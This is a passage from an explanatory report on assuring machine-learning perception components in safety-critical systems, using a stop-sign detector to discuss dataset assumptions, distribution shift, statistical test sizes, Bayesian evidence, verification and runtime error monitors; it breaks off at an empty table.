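Some limits are also much easier to enforce than others. Designers can keep a car off motorways and prevent it from starting a journey in fog, but they cannot make it avoid every sign that is more than 50% obscured, because it would have to find the sign first. Writing such a limit into the ODD does not protect the car. The designers need to know how often such signs occur and count them as misses, or find the signs another way, such as from a map.

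### What the dataset takes for granted

Hawkins's car is meant for British roads, but his images come from Germany. He requires every sign in the data to be one found on UK roads, and the team meets this requirement by removing images of signs that the UK doesn't use. The data still has no images of signs that exist only in Britain.

Stop signs look much the same in Germany and Britain, but most appear on the right of the picture in Germany, where drivers keep right, and on the left in Britain. If the detector had learned to use position as a clue, it might miss signs in Britain. Models do learn such clues. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Tests on more German images would not reveal a reliance on position, because the clue would work there too.

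The camera is also different. Hawkins accepts the images because the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. He notes in a footnote that the camera's position on the vehicle also matters, but he doesn't report checking it. The team also starts from a network it had used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles meet similar driving scenes. A truck's camera may be mounted much higher than a car's. Further training probably corrects for much of this difference, but only a test on pictures from the car's own camera would show how much.

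There were also too few images with heavy rain, so the team generated more with an AI image model. People then checked a random sample for relevance and accuracy. Their check shows that the rain looks right to people, but the detector might respond to details that people ignore, and real rain also leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road. If the test images contain generated rain too, a good score shows only that the detector works on generated rain. A much smaller set of photographs taken in real heavy rain would be better evidence of how it performs in those conditions.

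The reported miss rate also depends on how completely the signs are labelled. People mark the signs in each image mostly by hand, and the test counts a miss only where somebody has marked a sign. A sign too faint for either the labeller or the detector to notice doesn't count as a miss, so the reported rate could be too low in the conditions that make signs hard to see.

### Requirements that accuracy leaves out

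The National Academies note that machine-learning researchers usually evaluate a model only on its accuracy at the task. In the stop-sign example, the detector must also respond in time. A car travelling at 20 m/s must begin to brake about 67 metres from the sign. If the decision needs the first six frames, the sixth arrives when the car is 70 metres away, which leaves about 0.17 seconds to process the image and apply the brakes. Taking 0.3 seconds per image would not change a detector's accuracy score, but it would make the detector too slow for the car.

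Sensors also deteriorate. A lens gets scratched or dirty, and pixels stop working, so a camera that produced clear test images may not produce them three years later. Hawkins places a check in front of the detector that can reject images with too much noise, too little light or signs of camera damage, and a rejection can trigger a move to a safe state. This lets the detector's designers assume clean images, but the safety calculation then has to include the check's errors.

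In industrial plants, a model's performance can also depend on the network and on maintenance. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, covers AI in systems that control physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. It notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, and recommends asking vendors whether the devices can run without one. It also warns that changes to a production process can degrade a model. For example, a model that predicts generator failures from vibration may flag a new bearing as a fault because it vibrates differently from the old one.

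The same guidance gives the example of a fictional system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. One requirement is that false alarms be rare, which depends on how often generators fail as well as on the model. Suppose 2 of a company's 100 generators will fail next month. If the model catches 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines, it produces 1.8 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones on average. Engineers who find nothing wrong after nearly three out of four warnings may start to ignore them. The risk given in the example, if the model is wrong, is premature replacement of equipment. A missed failure seems worse, particularly if engineers rely on the model and inspect the generators less often.

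That kind of reliance changes the environment the model was supposed to fit into. Jackson says that E must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is operating, and he lists human habits and skills among the things that are hard to predict. If, before installing the model, a company measures how many faults its engineers catch, it should measure again afterwards.

### When the data and the world differ

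The National Academies give three causes of distribution shift. The training data may leave out part of the ODD, as Hawkins's original images mostly left out heavy rain. The data may come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Or the mix of cases may change, so that cases that were rare in training, and that the model handles badly, become common. The committee says this last problem often arises when a hospital adopts a medical-imaging system trained at a university hospital with a very different mix of patients.

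A change in the mix of conditions is the easiest of these to account for by calculation. If the team has measured the error rate in each condition, it can recalculate the overall rate with new weights, as in the fog example at the start of this section. This assumes that the error rate within each condition stays the same, which may be false if fog is thicker in the new place. The method also doesn't work for a condition for which the team has no real data, since there is no error rate to weight.

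The most direct way to find out is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a place that played no part in its development. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About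 one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Differences between patients may not explain the whole gap, since it also depends on how each side defined sepsis and its onset. For a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alerts, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. These results come from one health system and the version of the model it used in 2018 and 2019. Epic has since released a second version, which needs its own validation.

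### Assumptions that nobody can check in advance

External validation shows how a model performs in a place that already exists, but not how it will handle something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new kind of vehicle. The usual protection is a novelty detector, like the second network in SMIRK, which flags inputs that look too different from the training data. It is hard to know how well such a detector works, for reasons the National Academies explain.

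A neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. If all the vehicles in the training data have roughly the same height, the network may not represent height at all. A vehicle that is unusual only in its height will then have the same internal representation as an ordinary one, so comparing representations will not reveal the difference. Varied training data helps, but nobody can be sure that it varies in every way that future objects will.

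Engineers can test a novelty detector by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data and checking whether it flags them later. They can also vary how many kinds they leave out and extrapolate the trend. The results predict performance in service only if the omitted objects are representative of the new things that will turn up, and the committee finds that this assumption cannot be checked before deployment. Good test cases are scarce because once a team has pictures of an unfamiliar object, it will usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer new.

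Detecting when the car has left its ODD depends on a similar assumption, that the test data represent the ways a car can leave it. The committee recommends having independent teams specify and collect the data, which makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same thing. A team could also train on data up to 2022, for example, and test on vehicles that appeared afterwards. That would be better evidence than testing on surprises the team chose itself, but it still assumes that the surprises of the next few years will resemble those of the last few.

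### An assumption register

One practical way to keep track of all this is a register with a row for each assumption. Safety engineers already use similar tables for failures. One in *Safety* lists ways in which parts of a self-driving car could fail, with the effect, the means of detection and the response. A register that starts from assumptions can also include problems that occur when every part is working. In the illustrative version below, the Warsaw row benefits from hindsight, and the others concern the stop-sign car:

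| Assumption | Evidence | Test | Runtime check | Action if violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the A320's main legs compress soon after touchdown | Ordinary landings | Fast, banked landings on a wet runway | Load on each leg | None available to the crew in 1993 |
| At most 1.7% of stop signs are in fog | Weather records for the routes | Separate miss rates for fog and clear air | Log of visibility at each sign | Keep the car out of fog and recalculate |
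| The detector works as well in Britain as in Germany | Stop signs look alike in both countries | British images from the car's own camera | Comparison with stop signs on the map | Use only roads where the map shows every sign |
| Real heavy rain affects the detector as generated rain does | People inspected a sample of the images | Drives past signs in real heavy rain | Rain sensor | Slow down, then stop somewhere safe |
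| The brakes respond within 0.17 seconds of the sixth frame | Timings on the car's own computer | Timings under the heaviest load | Timestamp on every detection | Lower the car's top speed |
| New objects will resemble those in the novelty tests | Lists from independent teams | None that can settle it before deployment | Novelty detector and incident reports | Narrow the ODD, collect data and retrain |

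Filling in the last column early shows which assumptions have no safe response. A designer who had to write "none" in the Warsaw row might have asked for an override. When no test is decisive, as in the bottom row, the system depends more on the runtime check and the response.

Each runtime check also needs a threshold. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which an industrial system returns to control without AI, and the fog assumption could have one too. Under that assumption, a fleet that has passed 1,000 stop signs should have met at most about 17 in fog. If the log shows 30, each on a different day, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the team should act without waiting for a missed sign. If all 30 were on the same foggy morning, the log is much weaker evidence about the climate, and the team needs to record more days before it can judge the assumption.

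## What can tests of the model establish before deployment?

A test can show, at a stated level of confidence, that a model's error rate is below some limit in the conditions the test covers. The lowest limit a test can support depends mainly on how many independent cases the team can collect. A few thousand stop signs are enough to test the detector in the earlier sections, but no team could feasibly collect enough cases to confirm the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical systems.

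### Verification data

Hawkins has his team prepare three sets of data. The developers train many candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data, a set-aside 20% of the images in each class. People who took no part in development create the verification data, which the team uses only to check the chosen model.

The team needs fresh data for that check because choosing the candidate with the best score favours lucky ones. Suppose the developers train 100 candidates, each of which misses 1 sign in 500 on average, and test each on its own 500 signs. About 37 of them will miss none. The developers will choose one of these, and it will still miss 1 sign in 500 on average after deployment.

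*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) recommends collecting verification data with the aim of testing models "to breaking point". The people collecting the data look for realistic ways the model could fail, and they don't show the developers what they find. If the developers saw a photograph of a snowy sign that the model had missed, they could train on it and produce a model that detects that sign but still misses other snowy signs. For more critical models, the guidance suggests stronger separation between development and verification, such as using data from different hospitals or having a different organisation verify the model.

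Verification data therefore deliberately differs from ordinary driving, so the error rate measured on it is not the error rate on the road. The detector in the earlier fog example misses about 1 sign in 3,400 when 1% of signs are in fog, but it would miss about 1 in 200 on a verification set with half its signs in fog. To estimate the rate on the road, the team has to reweight the results as in that example or collect another sample with the same mix of conditions as the road.

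### How many passes are enough?

If a detector misses a fraction p of signs, and each miss is independent of the others, it detects all of n signs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose n is large enough to make this at most 0.05. A detector with a miss rate of p or worse would then get a perfect score no more than 1 time in 20, so a perfect score supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below p. Solving for n gives:

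n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below 5% takes 59 test cases without a miss. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, and the detector's requirement of 1 in 2,700 takes 8,087. The 95% is the probability that a detector exactly at the limit would fail the test, not the probability that this detector is good enough.

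One miss doesn't make the claim impossible, but the team needs more signs to support it. The probability of at most one miss is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and this is now the quantity that must not exceed 0.05. These are the numbers of signs needed for various numbers of misses:

| Misses in the whole test | Miss rate below 5% | Below 0.1% | Below 1 in 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,995 | 8,087 |
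| 1 | 93 | 4,742 | 12,807 |
| 2 | 124 | 6,294 | 16,997 |
| 3 | 153 | 7,752 | 20,933 |

If the detector misses one of 8,087 signs, the team can claim only that its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,700. The team should also fix the number of signs and the number of misses allowed before it starts. If it plans for 8,087 signs and extends the test to 12,807 only when it sees a miss, a detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. The team also cannot retrain the detector on the missed sign and keep the earlier passes, because those passes came from a different model.

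Good detectors often fail these tests. A detector that misses 1 sign in 5,000 comfortably meets the requirement but has only a 20% chance of detecting all 8,087 signs. A test that allows three misses in 20,933 signs raises its chance of passing to about 40%. The extra signs reduce the risk of rejecting a good detector while keeping the risk of accepting a bad one at 5%.

The team needs many more test cases if it wants a separate claim for each combination of conditions. Hawkins's list of weather, light and sign damage gives 1,728 combinations. At 59 signs each, the team needs about 102,000 test cases to support a miss rate below 5% in every combination. To support a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 5.2 million. Even a detector that misses only 1 sign in 1,000 in every combination would miss about 102 signs in the smaller test, and about 99 combinations would fail because they had at least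 one miss.

### When test images are correlated

All these figures apply only to independent cases, and pictures of the same sign are not independent. If the camera takes 40 frames of each sign, a set of 3,000 frames contains only 75 signs. Suppose the detector always finds a sign in all its frames or in none. The test then has 75 independent results, and a perfect score supports only a miss rate below 3.9%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent frames.

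Real frames are usually less correlated than that. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of cases as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same sign. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 frames count as about 610 cases and support a limit of roughly 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 146 and support a limit of 2%.

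A test without misses can't show how misses cluster, so the team has to estimate ρ from other data. They can avoid this by counting each sign once, although signs passed on the same drive still share the weather and any dirt on the lens. Synthetic images made from one photograph, such as ten rainy versions of it, also can't be counted as independent signs.

### Estimating performance by situation

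Few teams could test every combination of conditions to the same standard, so it helps to know where the evidence is thin. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes tracking this by dividing the ODD into situations, such as "rainy night", and keeping a separate estimate for each. The data can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the model processes real traffic but controls nothing.

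If the model has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, its estimated success rate there is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). The uncertainty of this estimate is 2/(r + s + 2), which is 1 with no data and falls as cases accumulate. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian when the estimated probability of rain is 80%, the miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry count. CUBICS calculates the overall success rate by weighting each situation's estimate by how often that situation is believed to occur. The result includes uncertainty about both these frequencies and the success rates.

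Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector on 10,000 images from the BDD100K driving dataset. These are some of their results for pedestrians:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

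The pooled figure does not show that performance was poor in foggy twilight or that data for those conditions were scarce. Combining the situations gave the same overall rate of 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty.

Herd and colleagues present foggy twilight mainly as a case for more testing or for restricting deployment. There is already fairly good evidence that the detector is worse in those conditions. It detected 5 of 22 pedestrians, which gives a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 45%, well below the clear-day rate. That interval is valid only if the 22 pedestrians are independent, and several of them may have been in the same image. CUBICS relies on the same assumption within every situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in conditions that their situations don't distinguish, such as dark clothing at night. They also count a distant,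 half-hidden pedestrian the same as one directly in front of the car.

The starting assumptions matter most where data is scarce. The dataset had one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an estimated detection rate of 33%, because it starts from 50% when it has no data, which is generous for a safety claim. Wrong labels can also make a rare situation look better than it is. When the researchers moved even a small share of the clear-day results into foggy twilight, the estimate there rose visibly.

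Defining situations in more detail would separate more causes of failure but leave less data for each situation. A grid as fine as Hawkins's would have an average of about 14 of the test's 24,650 pedestrians per situation. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which pool evidence across similar situations, but someone then has to justify which situations are similar. They also cite Popov's *Dynamic safety assessment of autonomous vehicle* (2025), which presents another Bayesian method that lets failure rates depend on driving conditions.

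### Very low failure rates

It is practical to test the requirement of 1 miss in 2,700. At 250 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a car passes the 8,087 signs needed for the test in about 32,000 miles. But that requirement assumes the manufacturer allows detector errors to cause one failure to slow in 100,000 miles. If the manufacturer allowed only one in 100 million miles, the same test would take about 32 million miles.

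Kalra and Paddock made a calculation of this kind for whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven at the time. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to do this. By then the manufacturer would probably have changed the software many times.

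Aviation has much stricter limits on failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. One copy would take 1.14 million years to fail on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a single failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

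Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. An assessor who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini don't regard the requirements as excessive, though, because even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

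Finding and fixing errors has diminishing returns because common errors turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system under test. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times the estimate. The data concerns ordinary software, but a team that retrains a detector on its misses will probably also find the common kinds of missed sign first. The retrained detector can also miss signs that the old one detected.

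According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software validation at its most demanding safety level. The standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Using prior evidence

If a team has built similar detectors before, Bayesian inference can combine that experience with the test results. This requires the assessor to choose a prior, the probability given to each possible miss rate before the test, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

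Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% sure that the detector misses no more than 1 sign in 27,000." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. For the claim that the miss rate is at most L, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 27,000 and the other 10% just above L. After n passes, confidence in the claim is:

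θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence (90%) and ε is the miss rate it refers to (1 in 27,000). With L at 1 in 2,700, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 2,240 passes, instead of the 8,087 that the classical test requires. It takes about 4,670 passes if the prior confidence is 80%, and about 8,830 if it is 50%. The last figure is higher than the classical one, although the 95% here is the assessor's confidence in this detector, which it is not in the classical test.

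The saving depends on θ, which needs its own evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, after n successes in n projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would therefore take eight earlier detectors, each missing no more than 1 sign in 27,000. Confirming that rate for even one of them would take about 81,000 signs without a miss. The new detector would also have to be similar enough to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini find no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

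Confidence in a very low failure rate comes almost entirely from the prior. If an assessor is 90% sure that a failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per demand and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁹, a million demands without a failure would raise confidence in the claim from 90% to 90.008%.

### Making rare events less rare

Another reply is to test faster than real time, which helps when tests run faster than the system receives inputs in use. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, so the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion requirement is 16 days. A system that receives ten inputs a second gains nothing at that test speed. A team could run a detector on stored images much faster than a camera produces them, but the team would soon run out of different signs.

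A simulator can supply more test cases, and rare-event simulation concentrates on those most likely to cause failures. Suppose the detector fails mainly when a low sun shines behind a half-hidden sign on a wet road. These conditions occur on 1 approach in 10,000, and the detector misses half of the signs in them. Simulating ordinary driving would produce an average of one such miss in 20,000 approaches. If the team simulates only those conditions, 200 approaches give about 100 misses. Multiplying the measured miss rate of one half by 1 in 10,000 gives the amount those conditions add to the overall miss rate.

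Importance sampling is the general form of this method. The simulator draws difficult cases more often than they occur in reality, and each result is weighted by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. Another technique, splitting, divides a rare event into stages. Suppose the detector fails to report a sign by 60 metres on 1 approach in 100, by 40 metres on 1 in 100 of those failures, and by 20 metres on 1 in 100 of the failures at 40 metres. The overall probability of failure is then one in a million. The team can estimate the probability of each stage from a few thousand runs by restarting the simulation from approaches that reached the previous stage.

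These methods assume that the team knows how often the difficult conditions occur. If the team assumes that low sun coincides with a wet road on 1 approach in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The methods also assume that the detector makes the same misses in the simulator as on the road, and that the sampling covers every condition in which it fails. If nobody thinks to simulate signs on school buses, the calculation can give a precise and reassuring figure that leaves them out.

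### Asking less of each part

Designers can also arrange the system so that no single part needs a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli examine three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together in about 3 runs in a trillion. At one run a second, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ an hour. If the versions don't fail independently, it could be as high as 10⁻² an hour.

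It is hard to justify assuming that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. For detectors, a faded sign behind a branch is such an input. A short test can't establish independence either. If each version rarely fails, joint failures may be common enough to break the requirement but too rare to appear in a century of testing.

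A monitor and fallback of a different kind are more promising. Hawkins and colleagues note in the AMLAS guidance that redundancy from components that don't use machine learning may reduce what developers have to demonstrate about the learned component. In the stop-sign example, the monitor and fallback raised the detector's allowed miss rate from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 2,700, which cut the number of signs needed to test it from 74,892 to 8,087.

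But that saving assumes that the monitor misses only 10% of the detector's errors. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 10%, the team needs a test in which the monitor catches at least 29 detector errors and misses none. A detector that misses 1 sign in 2,700 makes 29 errors in about 78,000 signs, so waiting for natural errors removes the saving. The team can produce errors faster with difficult images, but it must then assume that the monitor catches those errors as often as it catches natural ones. Tests of the complete system can check some of these assumptions.

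Some architectures need a different kind of evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a system's structure can lead to a simple formula for confidence in it. The best-known case pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it might contain no faults. The probability that both fail on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the detector misses 1 sign in 2,700 and an assessor gives a 1% chance that the simple channel has a fault, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 270,000. This argument is reasonable for a short piece of logic that an engineer can check completely. It wouldn't cover a backup that looks up stop signs on a map, because the map could be out of date even if the program were perfect.

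### What the haze result leaves open

Robustness testing measures how much an input can change before the model stops meeting its requirement. In Hawkins's haze test, for example, the detector kept its required average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. He intends this result to help show that the detector is at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver. But the test compared the detector with the 0.90 threshold, and nobody measured how well drivers did on the same images.

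It is possible to estimate roughly what a haze level of 0.5 means on the road. Suppose it means that each pixel is half the original picture and half plain haze. In uniform fog, the fraction of light from an object that gets through falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% remains. A sign at distance d in fog with visibility V then has a haze level of 1 − 0.05^(d/V):

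| Visibility | Haze on a sign at 80 m | At 67 m | At 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The car must begin to brake about 67 metres from the sign. At that distance, haze reaches 0.5 when visibility falls to about 290 metres. The illustrative ODD allowed visibility down to 100 metres, where the haze at 67 metres would be far above any level for which Hawkins reports a passing score. On these assumptions, the result covers light fog but not the thicker fog in which the car might operate.

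Even in light fog, the result doesn't fully establish how well the detector will work. Real fog forms droplets on the lens and scatters light from headlamps, and uniform haze reproduces neither effect. The required score is also an average, so the detector could miss many distant signs and still reach it by doing well on near ones.

Testing at separate haze levels can also miss a failure between them. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network that predicts stopping distances is safe at every tested value except three. Formal verification avoids such gaps by proving a property for every value in a range. A common method uses a program to calculate the range of values each unit in the network could produce, given the range each pixel could take. If the score for "stop sign" stays above its threshold throughout its calculated range, no change within the pixel ranges can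 make the detector miss the sign. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the program may fail to prove a property that holds. Splitting the problem into smaller cases narrows the ranges, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Such proofs have worked for small networks with few inputs. Hawkins and colleagues cite a collision-avoidance network for drones, which researchers proved gives no inconsistent advice in certain regions of its input space. Proofs are much harder for networks that process camera images. The National Academies judge verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and report that researchers still compare the methods on small image datasets.

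Proofs about pixel changes may also be of little use for judging how a model handles weather. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user learns hardly anything about rain from a guarantee that the answer for one image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06. The guarantee also doesn't show that the original answer was right. Haze is a more useful change to test, because a single number describes it and an engineer can relate that number to visibility. The National Academies suggest going further, by training a generative model to imitate real changes in weather and then verifying the detector against everything that model can produce. How well the proof applies to real weather would then depend on how accurately the model imitates it.

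To get the missing evidence for fog, the team could photograph stop signs from the car in real fog on many different days and record the visibility each time. If it grouped the signs by visibility and tested the model on 59 different signs in each group, detecting all 59 in a group would support a miss rate below 5% at that visibility. The team could also compare these photographs with the artificially hazy ones to see whether the model misses the same signs in both.

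## How can a system detect that its learned component is wrong?

A running system usually has no correct answer to compare its model's output with. If the car already knew where the stop signs were, it wouldn't need a detector. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and explain that engineers therefore monitor substitutes, such as changes in the mix of inputs. A runtime monitor can only look for signs that tend to accompany errors, and the main kinds of monitor use different signs:

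| Monitor | What it observes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Position, speed, weather and light | The model works well enough inside the ODD, and the sensors show when the car has left it |
| Input-quality check | Noise, brightness, missing or late data | Bad inputs stand out on the chosen measures |
| Out-of-distribution (novelty) detector | Distance between an input and the training data | Errors occur mainly on unfamiliar inputs, and the distance reflects what is unfamiliar about them |
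| Confidence threshold | The model's score for its own output | Wrong outputs get lower scores than correct ones |
| Plausibility check | Agreement with physics, earlier outputs or another sensor | The other source of information doesn't share the model's mistake |

### Checks on the surroundings and the input

An ODD check compares measurements with limits the designers wrote down. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers may be able to verify and certify such a check because it usually consists of explicit rules. The measurements are harder to trust. The National Academies describe a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. GPS can show which road the car is on, but recognising fog may take a camera and a second learned model. If that model misses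 the fog, the check raises no alarm and the car keeps driving itself outside its ODD.

Input-quality checks look for defects in the data itself. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data, which can come from software bugs as well as broken sensors. Which defects a check detects depends on what it measures. If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture, a check on brightness and noise finds nothing wrong, because every frame is sharp and well lit. Comparing each frame with the previous one would reveal the fault at once.

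Engineers can also compare inputs or outputs over days or weeks. If a fleet normally reports 250 stop signs per 1,000 miles and now reports 200 on the same routes, something has probably gone wrong. But the count doesn't show which signs the detectors missed, and it arrives too late to help the cars that missed them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

None of these checks would flag a clear, well-lit photograph of something the model has never seen. Most novelty detectors look for such images using the model's features, the numbers the network computes just before its output. The detector stores a summary of the training images' features and raises an alarm if a new image's features are too far from it.

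A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the new image's features, μ is the average for a class and Σ describes how the features vary in training. It measures each difference relative to the usual variation, so a feature 4 units from the average counts as 2 if its standard deviation is 2, and as 8 if its standard deviation is 0.5. The monitor uses the distance to the nearest class.

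The distance can only reflect differences that the network represents, which is why it missed the vehicle of unusual height in the earlier example. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced the same failure in an experiment. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task did not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than chance.

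Larger networks trained on more varied images represent more differences, but Li and colleagues found that progress was slow. They trained a linear classifier on features from both the familiar images and the unfamiliar ones it would have to detect, an advantage no real monitor has. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's area under the curve fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set. They call this error irreducible, although strictly it is a limit only for linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might do better, but a real monitor would still have no examples of the unfamiliar images it had to detect.

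That lack of examples also makes a detector hard to tune. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar set, the Mahalanobis detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions chosen for one set made it worse on others. A team that tunes its monitor to detect unusual lorries may therefore make it less likely to detect an unusual bicycle.

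Adding an "anything else" class to the model has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The approach works only if the team can collect examples similar to the unexpected inputs the system will receive.

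### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss many errors, because models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues measured how many. They ran two networks on ordinary test images combined with each of 27 sets of unfamiliar or altered images. They simulated a perfect detector by using the known labels to reject every image from outside the ordinary set.

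In 18 of these experiments, the added images showed kinds of object that the network had not learned to name. In most of those 18, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the added images were brightened, blurred, pixelated or altered to fool the network, and in those cases it also rejected many correct outputs. For example, moderate brightening reduced one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct outputs for every wrong one.

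The 7% figure depends on the mix of images, and it is probably far too low for most real systems. The network gets every unfamiliar object wrong, so a test with many such objects contains many errors that a perfect novelty detector would catch. Suppose that in service only 1 image in 100 shows an unfamiliar object, and the network still gets 6.3% of the others wrong. In 10,000 images, the detector would catch 100 errors and miss about 624, or 86% of all errors.

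Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score a monitor by the wrong outputs it rejects. The choice of score affects which monitor looks best. Of the six monitors they compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at finding unfamiliar images. It records the range of each feature in the training data and raises an alarm when a new image falls outside the resulting box. They also improved a simple version of it by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. This shrank the box and raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were real stayed at about 68%.

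Later studies mostly support the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition of a good monitor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 novelty detectors on 56 models and found that the detectors can separate unfamiliar images even from familiar ones that the model misclassifies. The study presents this as a strength because it shows that the detectors do more than pick out the model's errors. It is also a concern for safety engineers, because such a detector will tend to accept familiar images that the model has misclassified.

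### Confidence and the option to reject

A monitor can look for errors more directly by using the model's own confidence. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns the network's final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The simplest monitor takes the largest of these numbers and rejects the output if it is below a threshold. This is selective prediction. Raising the threshold reduces the error rate on the outputs that the system accepts, but the system then accepts fewer of them. Here is how that might look for a classifier that gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong:

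| Least confident outputs rejected | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate on accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
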